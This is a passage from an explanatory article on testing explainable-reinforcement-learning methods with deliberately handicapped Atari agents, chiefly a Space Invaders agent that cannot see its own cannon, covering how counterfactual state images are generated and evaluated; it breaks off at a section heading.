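# Flawed Atari agents that cannot see a key object, as tests of whether explanations reveal a defect

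## Why researchers break an agent to test an explanation

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. Over millions of steps, the network shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. The resulting program, called an agent, can become very good at a video game even though its makers cannot say why it makes any particular move. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply the reasons, usually as pictures, short videos or sentences. To test whether an explanation is useful, they sometimes break an agent on purpose and see whether the explanation helps people find the fault.

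Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this sort in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents to play the Atari game Space Invaders, and both earned almost the same average score. One agent could not see its own laser cannon, the ship it steers along the bottom of the screen, because the researchers had masked that region. They asked sixty people with no expertise in machine learning which agent was flawed, first after watching each agent play a full game and again after studying pictures intended to explain the agents' choices.

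### The game and the agent

In Space Invaders, aliens advance down the screen in formation, speeding up as the round goes on, while the player shoots at them from below. The objects that matter are the yellow aliens, the white bullets, the three orange barriers that give cover, and the green laser cannon, which the 2021 paper calls the green ship. The player has six actions: stay still, fire, move left, move right, or move either way while firing.

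An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into a choice among those actions. Here the policy is a neural network. Its input is the current frame and the three before it, each converted to grey, cropped and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. The input includes several frames because a single frame shows where a bullet is but not which way it is travelling. Four layers of image filters and one further layer reduce these 25,600 brightness values to a list of 256 numbers, which a final layer converts into a probability for each action. In the paper's notation, *s* is the game state, *z* = *A*(*s*) is the list of 256 numbers, and π(*z*) is the resulting set of probabilities, so the whole agent is the function π(*A*(*s*)). Anything on the screen can influence the choice only through *z*.

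Training adjusts the agent's network to raise the score. It doesn't directly control why the network chooses a move, so two networks can reach the same score while relying on different parts of the screen. The normal and flawed agents are an extreme case of this, and their difference can't be detected from the score.

### Saliency maps, counterfactual images and video summaries

A saliency map is an image that marks which parts of a frame most affect an agent's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the frame at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. Patches that changed it a lot appear bright. When they watched a strong Space Invaders agent play, they could not tell whether it sprayed shots at dense clusters of aliens or picked out individual targets. In the saliency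 videos, a single alien lit up before the agent fired at it, so they concluded that the agent aims at individual aliens.

Counterfactual images help explain why an agent did not choose a different action. Each starts from a real frame, the query state, and changes it as little as possible until the agent should choose that other action. In an example from Olson and colleagues, the agent moves left and shoots in the real frame but moves right when one alien is removed. The viewer infers that the alien had something to do with the original choice. A Pacman example in *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) shows the method's appeal more clearly. An agent fails to take the shortest route to a pill, and an observer cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has not found the route. In the counterfactual frame the ghost is gone and the agent takes the short route, which suggests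 that it was avoiding the ghost.

Video summaries leave single decisions alone and show the agent's behaviour at selected moments. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced, selects the moments at which the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's own estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, and scores each state by the gap between its best and worst action:

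I(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), with both taken over all actions *a*.

For a driver, the algorithm would give a high score to approaching a motorway exit, because missing it loses a lot of time, and a low score to choosing between two equally quick side streets. In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games of Pacman and kept five clips of 40 steps each. People who saw these clips picked the better of two agents more often than people who saw random clips or the opening of the game.

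Saliency maps and counterfactual images are local explanations, since they concern one decision at a time, whereas a summary is global. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined saliency maps with video summaries of Pacman agents. They found that the maps help show what information an agent uses, while the summaries help show what it is trying to achieve. The blind Space Invaders agent has a fault in the information it uses, and its play looks normal enough that a good selection of clips would probably not reveal this fault.

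### The missing answer key

Suppose a saliency map highlights a particular alien. To check the map, researchers would need to know what the network relied on. Nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network, which is why researchers want an explanation and also why the explanation is hard to evaluate.

People often judge explanations by their plausibility, which can mislead them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a well-known explanation of how agents play Breakout, the game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up behind them. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Using a version of the game that let them rearrange its objects, they shifted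 and mirrored the brick pattern and found that the highlighting did not reliably follow. The experiment discredited the tunnel explanation but did not establish the correct one.

They also counted how often researchers had tested claims based on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, beyond saying where it was "looking", and three came with further experimental evidence. Olson and colleagues cite a more basic worry from 2018 work by Julius Adebayo and co-workers, which found that some saliency methods produce the same results after a network's learned parameters are replaced with random ones. Such a map may look sensible but have nothing to do with what the network learned.

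Planting a flaw in an agent gives researchers something they otherwise lack, a known fact against which to check an explanation. If the cannon's pixels never reach the network, the sight of the cannon cannot be a reason for anything the agent does. An explanation that presents the visible cannon as important to this agent is therefore wrong, and researchers can tell this without interpreting the agent's behaviour. They can also grade people's answers by asking participants which object the agent cannot see and checking whether they name the cannon.

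Breaking the agent gives researchers only one known fact to check an explanation against. They know that the agent ignores the cannon's pixels, but not why it shoots at one alien rather than its neighbour. A method could therefore correctly show that the agent ignores the cannon and still be wrong about why it chose that alien. The test also works only if the flaw is hard to find by other means. If the agent scored badly or played oddly, people could spot the flaw without an explanation.

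### Why not just ask people, or have them predict the next move?

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask viewers whether it helped. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, state the assumption behind these ratings: "If enough people feel that they understand, then they do."

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They therefore knew each agent's true goal in advance, just as researchers know a flaw they have planted. One hundred participants saw four types of explanation, guessed the agent's goal from the four options, and rated each type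 from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goal (chance: 25%) | Rated ease of identifying the goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action, stated in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the stated next action almost as well as the training video, but were right about half as often with it. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, though it came second in accuracy. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since about a fifth of the 48 most confident answers about the stated next action were correct. In a Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, participants who saw counterfactual images made with the Olson group's method scored higher on understanding the agents than participants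 who saw none, but were less satisfied.

Asking people to predict the agent's next action is a more serious alternative, because their predictions can be checked against what the agent does. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say the method is easy to verify and usable in almost any environment. They also note that the action may be easy to guess, that a single action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of them to reach a goal, and that the test can't be used with explanations that mention the next action.

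Olson and colleagues considered action prediction but rejected it for Atari because agents can succeed at such games in unintuitive ways. People's predictions may therefore be poor, sometimes worse than random guessing, even with explanations. They relied on a study from their own university (an earlier version is *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). In it, 124 participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Before each decision, they predicted which quadrant of the map the agent would attack. Afterwards, three of the four groups saw saliency maps, bars showing expected rewards, or both. When the agent's choice was unintuitive, no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the participants who saw no explanations predicted correctly. Accuracy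 did not appear to improve during the session. It seems to have depended largely on how surprising the agent's move was.

Action prediction is also a weak test of whether an explanation reveals a defect, because agents can take the same action for different reasons. The normal and flawed agents may both move left and fire in a given frame, and a person could predict both moves correctly without learning which agent can see the cannon.

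### What exactly a test measures

Detecting a flaw means saying which of several agents is flawed, while diagnosing it means saying what the flaw is, for example that the agent cannot see its laser cannon. In the Oregon State experiment, detection rose from 57 to 90 percent among participants who saw the generated counterfactual images, but detection is the easier task. Someone who guesses between two agents is right half the time, while someone who must also guess which of the four objects is invisible gets both answers right one time in eight.

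The images can be judged on realism, validity and faithfulness, but the literature mixes up these terms. Realism is how closely a generated frame resembles the actual game, so a frame covered in specks of "snow" has low realism. Validity is the share of counterfactual frames that make the agent take the intended action when fed back to it. If a method produces 100 frames that should make the agent move right, and it moves right in 60 of them, validity is 0.6. Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly identifies what drives the agent's choices. An image that implies the flawed agent is watching its cannon is unfaithful, even if it looks realistic.

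Olson and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean realism, while Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, use it to mean faithfulness, or agreement with the agent's reasoning. With no known correct explanation to compare against, they measure faithfulness indirectly by degrading the input. If a saliency map highlights the right pixels, degrading those pixels should disturb the agent's output more than degrading others.

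An image can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Olson and colleagues point out that an agent may assign a high probability to the intended action in a frame that any human would immediately recognise as fake. It may also do so after pixel changes too small for anyone to notice, in which case the frame looks real but gives the viewer no explanation. A recorded frame from an earlier game, in which the agent acted differently, is completely realistic. But if several aliens have vanished and the cannon has moved, the viewer cannot tell which difference changed the agent's choice.

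## Making an agent that is blind but still plays well

Olson and colleagues describe four designs other than hiding the laser cannon, none of which produced a usable agent.

### Four designs that failed

When half of the screen was hidden, the agent played only in the half it could see. This was reasonable, since it could not aim at aliens or dodge bullets on the hidden side. But a viewer who watches the cannon avoid one side of the screen for a whole game has a good idea of what is wrong before looking at any explanation.

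Removing the bullets also made the defect visible to viewers, because the agent hid under the barriers. An agent that can't see shots coming can't dodge them, so it does well to stay under cover.

The agent never played well when it could not see the enemies, so its score alone would distinguish it from a normal agent.

Removing the barriers from the agent's view had the opposite problem, because it made no difference. The barriers stand in fixed places, and the agent learned those places without seeing them. Training rewards results, so if shots from certain positions keep hitting a barrier and earning nothing, the network can learn to fire from elsewhere even when it can't see the barrier. The agent also couldn't see the holes that bullets make in the barriers, but it evidently played well enough without that information.

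### What a planted flaw needs

These failures suggest two requirements for a useful planted flaw. It must not show in the score, which rules out hiding the enemies, or in the style of play, which rules out hiding the bullets or half of the screen. It must also remove something that a normal agent uses to choose its actions, which rules out hiding the barriers. If neither agent's choices depend on seeing the barriers, a perfect explanation would show no difference between the agents on this point, and people who failed to tell them apart would have understood the explanation correctly.

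It is hard to hide an important object from an agent without lowering its score, because the more the agent needs to see the object, the more its play should suffer. The cannon seems to be one of the few objects that matter but can be hidden without much harm to play. A player has to know roughly where the cannon is to aim and dodge, but may be able to manage without looking at it.

Researchers don't need an explanation method to test whether the normal agent relies on seeing its cannon. They could cover the cannon while the agent plays and measure how far its score falls. A large fall would show that the agent uses those pixels. If the score held up, the two agents might differ much less than their names suggest.

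### Which pixels the agent lost

The training program in Olson and colleagues' public code, *train_agent.py* (Greydanus, 2017), keeps a block of 160 rows from each game frame and shrinks it to 80 by 80 pixels. With the option named "agent", it then masks the bottom ten rows by setting them to zero, which makes them black across the full width of the screen. The cannon stays hidden in this strip because it only moves sideways.

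The mask covers an eighth of the picture. The program masks each frame before adding it to the stack of four that the network receives, so the agent can't see the cannon in older frames either.

An option named "barrier" blanks the ten rows just above the cannon's strip. Other options blank the top, bottom, left or right half, a central band, or a series of stripes. The program has no option that removes only the bullets or only the enemies. Those objects move, so removing them takes more than blanking a fixed block of pixels.

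The flawed agent trained with a mask over its cannon from the first frame, so it had millions of attempts in which to find another way to play. If the mask had been added only after training, an agent that had learned to steer by the sight of its cannon might have played badly, and its low score would have revealed the flaw.

### Network and training

The program builds the same network for both agents, except for the mask. Each of the four filter layers has 32 filters and halves the image's width and height, so together they reduce it from 80 by 80 pixels to 5 by 5. That leaves 32 × 5 × 5 = 800 numbers, which a further layer compresses into the list *z*. Olson and colleagues give the length of *z* as 256, but Huber and colleagues report a length of 32 for the agents, which they reused.

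Olson and colleagues trained the network with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which adds a second output. The "actor" output gives the action probabilities, and the added "critic" output, *V*(*s*), estimates how much reward will follow from state *s*. Many copies of the game run at once (20 by default in the public program), and each sends corrections to one shared network every 20 steps.

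The corrections depend on whether play went better or worse than the critic expected. With the program's default settings, the measure for an action taken in state *s*₀ is

advantage = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ*V*(*s*ₙ) − *V*(*s*₀)

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards over the next *n* steps, where *n* is at most 20, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Training makes the action more likely in similar states if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The program also trains the critic to make better estimates and adds a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. It caps each reward at one point, so hitting any alien counts equally in training, whatever the game awards for it.

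Olson and colleagues trained the flawed agent for 160 million game steps and the normal agent for 50 million frames, but steps and frames may not be the same unit. The public program counts one "frame" for each action and holds each action for seven game frames, so 160 million steps come to 1.12 billion game frames, or about seven months of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The flawed agent had about three times as much training as the normal one if the 50 million frames also count actions, or about 22 times as much if they are individual game frames.

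On either reading, the two agents differ in more than the mask. The extra training may have brought the flawed agent's score up to the normal agent's, and it may also have changed how the agent plays in other ways. Training also involves a lot of chance, so even two agents with the same view of the screen can end up with different habits. A difference between the two agents' explanations could therefore have causes other than the mask.

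Olson and colleagues give no figures for the agents' near-equal scores. Their public code includes a scoring program, *4frame_get_avg_score.py* (Greydanus, 2017), which by default plays 30 games, ends each one when the agent loses its first life, and averages the scores. If the group compared its agents this way, the near-equal scores cover only play up to the first lost life, and the agents might differ after that. The program can also apply the cannon mask to an agent trained on the full screen, so researchers could use it to test whether the normal agent relies on the masked pixels.

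### Missing pixels and missing information

"Blind" can mean that the agent receives none of the cannon's pixels, or that it has no information about where the cannon is. The mask guarantees only the first.

To make the difference exact, divide the four frames that the agent receives into the visible part, *u*, and the part under the mask, *c*. Since the program replaces *c* with zeros, the policy gives the same action probabilities whatever *c* contained:

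π(*u*, *c*) = π(*u*, *c*′) for every *c* and *c*′.

Researchers can therefore move the cannon anywhere in the strip without changing the flawed agent's choice, as long as the rest of the picture stays the same. But the visible part *u* may still contain clues about *c*, in which case the agent's choices can depend on the cannon's probable position even though the agent never sees its pixels.

An agent can lack an input without playing any worse. It does not need to see the barriers, for example, because they stay in place and the network can store their position in its learned parameters. The cannon moves, so the flawed agent would have to keep working out the cannon's position from what it can still see. The following explanation of how it might do this is based on the code and the rules of the game, not on experiments.

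The agent's own shots are the most obvious clue to the cannon's position. The mask hides a shot only while it is in the bottom strip. Since the shot travels straight up, its column shows where the cannon was when it fired. Its height shows roughly how long ago that was, and so how far the cannon could have moved since. The network can tell such a shot from an alien's bullet by comparing the several frames it receives.

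This clue goes out of date quickly. The network has no memory beyond its four frames, which span about a third of a second. It also receives no record of its actions, so it can't track the cannon by counting moves left and right. Once the last shot has gone and the cannon has moved for a while, the network has to rely on something else.

The agent may be relying on its own habits. If it tends to move right when the aliens move right, the cannon will usually be in a similar place whenever the aliens are in a given position, and the network could learn to use that pattern without ever seeing the cannon. The agent might also have found a way to play that hardly requires knowing where the cannon is, such as sweeping back and forth while firing constantly. The near-equal scores are consistent with all of these explanations.

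Researchers could find out which is right by taking a frame with a recently fired shot, moving the shot a few columns to one side, and seeing whether the agent changes direction as though its cannon had moved. Atrey and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment when they rearranged the bricks in Breakout. Researchers could also train a small separate model to predict the cannon's position from *z*. If that model succeeded, the information would be present in the network, though the agent might not be using it.

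This affects what counts as a correct explanation. The flawed agent certainly does not see its cannon, but it may still have information about the cannon's position. A counterfactual image in which the cannon stays still and a shot above it moves sideways could accurately depict an agent that uses shots to estimate its own position. A participant who concluded from this image that the agent keeps track of its cannon might be right, but would still have to answer "the cannon" when asked what the agent can't see.

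The mask also hides enemy bullets once they enter the bottom strip, just before they would hit. The agent can often work out where a bullet will land, because it has seen it falling in a straight line. Still, the diagnosis "it cannot see the laser cannon" is correct but incomplete. If the flawed agent dodges a little worse than the normal one, the cause might be the hidden cannon, the hidden bullets, or both.

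### Is a mask too artificial?

Huber and colleagues, whose team included Olson, later produced agents to compare by training them on Pac-Man with different rewards. They called this "a more natural method of obtaining different agents" than withholding information. They also argued that it makes a better test, because the agents play in noticeably different ways and participants have to analyse their strategies instead of "simply looking for objects that the agents ignore".

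The charge that masks are unnatural is the less convincing part of this argument. Programs that feed games to agents can lose information by accident. The public training code includes a warning that Space Invaders needs an odd number of game frames per action, because the game draws some bullets only on every other frame. An agent that saw only every eighth frame could miss those bullets every time. The code prevents this by reducing an even number by one. Without that line, a careless setting could make an agent blind to those bullets without its makers knowing. Robots with a dirty or badly aimed camera have much the same problem.

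The point about ignored objects is harder to answer. To identify the flawed Space Invaders agent, a person only needs to notice that one object never changes while others do. They don't need to understand why the agent shoots, when it dodges or what it is trying to do. Huber and colleagues argue that for tasks such as understanding an agent's strategy, counterfactual images must show both *what* has to change and *how*. A method could show the "how" poorly and still pass the cannon test.

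If researchers mask an object, they know from the program itself that the agent can't see it. Changing the reward doesn't give them the same certainty, because they know what they rewarded but not what the network learned to use. An agent rewarded only for eating power pills may still watch the ghosts closely, because it can't eat pills if it dies. If an explanation highlighted the ghosts, the reward wouldn't show whether the explanation was correct.

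Altered rewards also make it harder to keep the difference hidden. The average scores of Huber and colleagues' three Pac-Man agents ranged from 944 to 2,036 points, and the lowest scorer survived about nine times as long as the other two. This was not a problem in their study, which asked people to describe the agents' strategies. In a test of whether an explanation reveals a hidden defect, a gap that large could let people identify the flawed agent just by watching it play.

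## How the counterfactual images are made, and why an unseen object stays still

A useful counterfactual state must look like Space Invaders, stay close to the query state, and differ from it in a way that matters to the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted only five methods for generating counterfactual states. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

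*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, a 2019 workshop paper by Olson, Neal and colleagues, introduced counterfactual state explanation (CSE), the method behind the flawed-agent test. They also tried an existing technique, the Contrastive Explanation Method, which alters a frame's pixels directly. Even after a long search for good settings, it either returned the original frame or covered it in "snow". CSE instead uses neural networks that have learned what the game looks like from millions of frames.

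### Separating the frame from the action

CSE leaves the trained agent unchanged and trains new networks around it. It uses the agent's internal list of numbers *z* = *A*(*s*) and its action probabilities π(*z*). To collect training data for the 2019 version, Olson and colleagues let the agent play for 40 million steps, with a one-in-five chance of a random action at each step to add variety. They recorded the frames with the agent's action probabilities.

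An encoder, *E*, compresses each frame to 16 numbers. A generator, *G*, then redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the six action probabilities. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

*L*(reconstruction) = average of ‖*G*(*E*(*s*), π(*A*(*s*))) − *s*‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the redrawn frame and the original, averaged over the recorded frames. The encoder compresses the ordinary game frame, which includes the cannon even when the agent can't see it.

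The six probabilities are meant to control which action the agent would take in the generated frame. If the 16 numbers stay the same and the probabilities change from "move left" to "move right", the generator should draw a similar frame in which the agent would move right. The reconstruction loss alone doesn't produce this behaviour, because the 16 numbers can hold information about everything in the frame, including whatever led to the action. The generator can then redraw the frame without using the probabilities.

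Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) had the same problem with photographs of faces in *Fader Networks*. They wanted a network with settings for features such as glasses or age, but the part that drew the face learned to ignore the settings. They solved this by removing information about those features from the compressed code. If a face has the same code with and without glasses, only the setting determines whether the network draws the glasses. CSE applies this idea to the agent's action probabilities.

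To remove the information about the action, CSE uses a third network, the discriminator *D*. It learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

*L*(discriminator) = average of ‖*D*(*E*(*s*)) − π(*A*(*s*))‖²

Training pushes the encoder in the opposite direction, with an adversarial loss:

*L*(adversarial) = λ × average of −*H*(*D*(*E*(*s*))), where *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

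*H* is the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Entropy is zero if the prediction puts all its probability on one action and reaches its maximum, log 6 or about 1.79, if all six actions are equally likely. Because of the minus sign, the encoder lowers this loss by making the discriminator less certain. During training, the discriminator gets better at using any remaining clues to the action, and the encoder changes to remove them.

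The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with accurate redrawing. Olson and colleagues used a value of 20 in 2019. If λ is too high, the encoder discards so much that the frames stop looking real, and if it is too low, changing the probabilities barely changes the frame. For their work on faces, Lample and colleagues had to raise the corresponding weight gradually from zero over 500,000 training steps, because otherwise even low values disrupted the encoder.

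### Finding the nearest change of action

Suppose the agent moves left and a viewer wants to know what would make it move right. CSE looks for a plausible internal state, close to the current one, in which the agent would move right, and gives the generator the action probabilities for that state. Simply setting the probability of "right" to 1 and all others to 0 could produce an unrealistic frame, because the agent may never output those probabilities, in which case the generator has had no training on them.

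Searching among all possible values of *z* would be risky, because many combinations of numbers correspond to no game frame. CSE first trains a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks that maps *z* to a better-behaved space and back. Let *E*ʷ be the network that maps *z* to a point *w*, a list of 128 numbers in the 2019 version, and *D*ʷ the one that maps *w* back to *z*. Their loss is

*L*(autoencoder) = average of ‖*D*ʷ(*E*ʷ(*z*)) − *z*‖² + MMD

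The first term penalises information lost on the way there and back. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently two sets of points are spread out. In *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017), which introduced the design, this penalty pushes the compressed points towards a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian bell curve, which should leave fewer gaps between them. For two sets of points *X* and *Y*,

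MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *k* is a similarity score. CSE uses a standard one, which *Stylized Text Generation Using Wasserstein Autoencoders with a Mixture of Gaussian Prior* (2019) gives as *k*(*x*, *y*) = *C*/(*C* + ‖*x* − *y*‖²). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets cover the same regions, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel.

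The search then starts from the query state's own point, *E*ʷ(*A*(*s*)). Ideally it would find the nearest point at which the desired action *a*′ becomes the agent's most likely choice. In practice, CSE uses gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps, to minimise a combined score:

*ŵ* = the *w* that minimises ‖*w* − *E*ʷ(*A*(*s*))‖² + log(1 − π(*D*ʷ(*w*), *a*′))

The first term keeps the new point close to the old one. The second rewards a higher probability of the desired action by falling as that probability rises, from −0.69 at 50 percent to −2.30 at 90 percent and −4.61 at 99 percent.

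Finally, the generator draws the counterfactual state:

*s*′ = *G*(*E*(*s*), π(*D*ʷ(*ŵ*)))

The new internal state might correspond to one particular alien being gone, but only that state's six action probabilities reach the generator. The generator therefore draws whatever usually goes with those probabilities in frames that share the same 16 numbers. The result may well differ from the change that the search found in the agent's internal state.

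The training also never feeds the finished image back to the agent to check which action it chooses. Huber and colleagues think this is one reason CSE's images often fail to produce the intended action.

### Small objects and highlights

In the 2019 images, small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared. A shot covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the squared error. For the 2021 version, Olson and colleagues adopted loss clipping from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, in which Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the next frame of a game.

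Clipping replaces the loss with max(loss, *C*), where *C* is a small constant, so reducing the error below *C* no longer lowers the loss. In one set-up, Kaiser and colleagues chose *C* so that a pixel stopped affecting training once the network gave its correct value a probability above 97 percent. They found clipping crucial, and suspect that without it, training focuses too much on tiny improvements to large backgrounds and too little on small objects such as the ball in Pong.

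Viewers can mistake drawing errors for explanations. If a shot vanishes because the generator draws small objects badly, a viewer may conclude that the agent would have acted differently without the shot. Errors can also affect the main character. In the 2019 paper, a generated frame of the submarine game Seaquest contains two submarines instead of one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent supposedly moves left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

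Olson and colleagues added highlights, a coloured overlay that marks where the counterfactual state differs from the query state. The overlay can help viewers notice a missing alien, for example. But it depends only on the two images, so it marks drawing errors as well as meaningful changes.

Researchers could separate the two by having the generator redraw the query state with its original action probabilities. The redrawn frame and the counterfactual state would share the same 16 numbers, so any differences between them would come only from the change in probabilities.

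### Why the cannon stays in place

Olson and colleagues report that the cannon did not move in any counterfactual state for the flawed agent. The following explanation for this is an inference from the losses.

The generator needs the cannon's position to redraw a frame accurately, so the encoder can lower the reconstruction loss by storing that position in its 16 numbers. The adversarial loss penalises this only if the position helps the discriminator predict the agent's action. The flawed agent's choices don't respond to the cannon's pixels, so the encoder can store the position without penalty unless the position gives an indirect clue to the action. The search for a counterfactual state changes only the action probabilities, so the generator draws the cannon where it was.

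The aliens' positions affect what the agent does, so they help the discriminator predict the agent's actions. Training therefore pushes the encoder to discard some of the information about those positions, and the generator has to fill it in from the action probabilities. When those probabilities change, the aliens in the generated image change too.

For the normal agent, the cannon may be more like the aliens. Suppose this agent usually moves right near the left edge. The cannon's position then helps predict the action, so the encoder can store less of it without penalty than it could with the flawed agent. The generator has to place the cannon partly from the action probabilities, so the cannon can move when they change.

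A simplified formula makes the argument more exact. If the generator could learn perfectly and there were no clipping, it would minimise the squared error by drawing the average of all frames that share the same code *e* and the same action probabilities *p*:

*G*(*e*, *p*) = average of *s* over all frames with *E*(*s*) = *e* and π(*A*(*s*)) = *p*

If the code fixes the cannon's position, every frame in this average has the cannon in the same place, whatever the probabilities are. Otherwise, the average can depend on the probabilities, and the cannon may shift or blur. If a code and a set of probabilities never occur together in the recorded games, the formula doesn't apply, and the generator has to extrapolate with no guarantee about the result.

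Huber and colleagues similarly think CSE helps people identify the unseen object because its encoder removes information about the action and leaves irrelevant objects alone. They also made demanding examples by asking for the opposite of the agent's chosen action. In these, the cannon still didn't move for the flawed agent, but it changed in some images for the normal agent.

They found the same pattern with their own method, which is based on an image-translation network called StarGAN and has no encoder that removes information about the action. The effect therefore doesn't require such an encoder. Their method instead leaves the cannon unchanged because its training penalises changes that aren't needed to make the agent choose a different action.

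### When an unseen object could move

Even with the mask, the cannon's position may correlate with the flawed agent's choices, because the agent's earlier moves put the cannon where it is. If the agent has been moving right for a while, the cannon is probably towards the right of the screen, and the agent may well keep moving right. A discriminator could then use the cannon's position to predict the agent's action, even though the agent can't see the cannon.

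*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a similar problem in networks that learn to drive by copying a person. If the network can see the dashboard, it may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on. This works on recorded drives, where the light and the braking occur together, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only after the network brakes.

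They produced the same problem in three Atari games by adding an on-screen symbol that showed the player's previous action. Networks trained on these frames predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. But across the games and two simpler control tasks, networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or failed completely.

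CSE's discriminator also learns from recorded play, so it can use any correlation between the cannon's position and the action. If the correlation were strong, training would push the encoder to discard the position. The generator would then have to infer the position from the action probabilities, and might move the cannon when those changed. If it did, a viewer would wrongly conclude that the flawed agent could see its cannon.

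Evidence from text classifiers suggests that this kind of training removes the wrong information. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied attempts to remove a concept, such as a writer's gender, from a network's internal representation. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that adversarial training can fail to remove the concept, remove useful features that are only correlated with it, or both. In their experiments, adversarial training left some of the concept in place, and on most datasets it left about as much as an ordinary classifier contains.

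The cannon may therefore have stayed still partly because CSE's encoder failed to remove all the information that helped predict the action. A more thorough encoder might have removed the cannon's position too.

The correlation may also have been weak. If the flawed agent sweeps back and forth, for example, it passes through most positions in both directions, so the cannon's position is little help in predicting which way it will move next. The results of Huber and colleagues fit this explanation, since their method also learns from recorded frames and actions and could have picked up a strong correlation. Researchers could check this by training a small model to predict the flawed agent's action from the cannon's position alone.

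### When a visible object could stay still

A counterfactual state doesn't show everything the agent took into account. If removing an alien is enough to make the normal agent move right, the cannon can stay in the same place in the counterfactual state even though the agent also uses the cannon's position.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that decides who gets credit. The explanation "if your income was higher, you would be creditworthy" may be true, but it doesn't rule out that the applicant's skin color also influenced the decision.

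A single image with a still cannon is therefore weak evidence of blindness, and viewers need to see several. If the cannon moved in 20 percent of the normal agent's images, independently from one image to the next, there would still be an 11 percent chance that it stayed still in all of ten images. If it moved in only 10 percent, the chance would be 35 percent. These rates are illustrative, because Huber and colleagues say that the normal agent's cannon changes "sometimes" but give no figure.

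The barriers never move, so the generator has no example of one in a different place. It will probably draw them in the same place for any agent, even one that relies on them, although the holes in them may change. Someone trying to find the unseen object by looking for what stays still could reasonably choose the barriers.

Researchers could show viewers directly that an object is irrelevant instead of leaving them to infer it. Mertes and colleagues do this with what they call alterfactual explanations, images in which the irrelevant features change as much as possible without changing the program's decision or how close that decision is to flipping. For the flawed agent, researchers could show the cannon on the other side of the screen and tell viewers that the agent would still do the same thing.

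They tested the idea on a network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The generated images changed features such as the shoe's colour, and the network's decision stayed the same in 96 percent of cases. In their user study, alterfactual images helped people understand individual decisions better than counterfactual images did. The method works with two classes, so researchers would have to adapt it for an agent with six actions.

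Another option is to edit the game itself instead of generating images. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their agent receives a list of symbols instead of pixels, so they could add or remove one object without changing anything else. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They compared the agent's estimate of future reward with and without the pickaxe, and with and without the diamond. The estimate was highest with both present in 95.6 percent of the states they tested.

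This approach avoids drawing errors, and viewers don't have to guess which of several changes mattered. It is harder with pixels, but researchers could paint the Space Invaders cannon in a different position and record how often the normal agent changes its action. That would show how often the cannon's position alone affects the agent's choices, and therefore how strongly a cannon that stays still in the counterfactual images suggests that an agent cannot see it.

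### Using real frames instead

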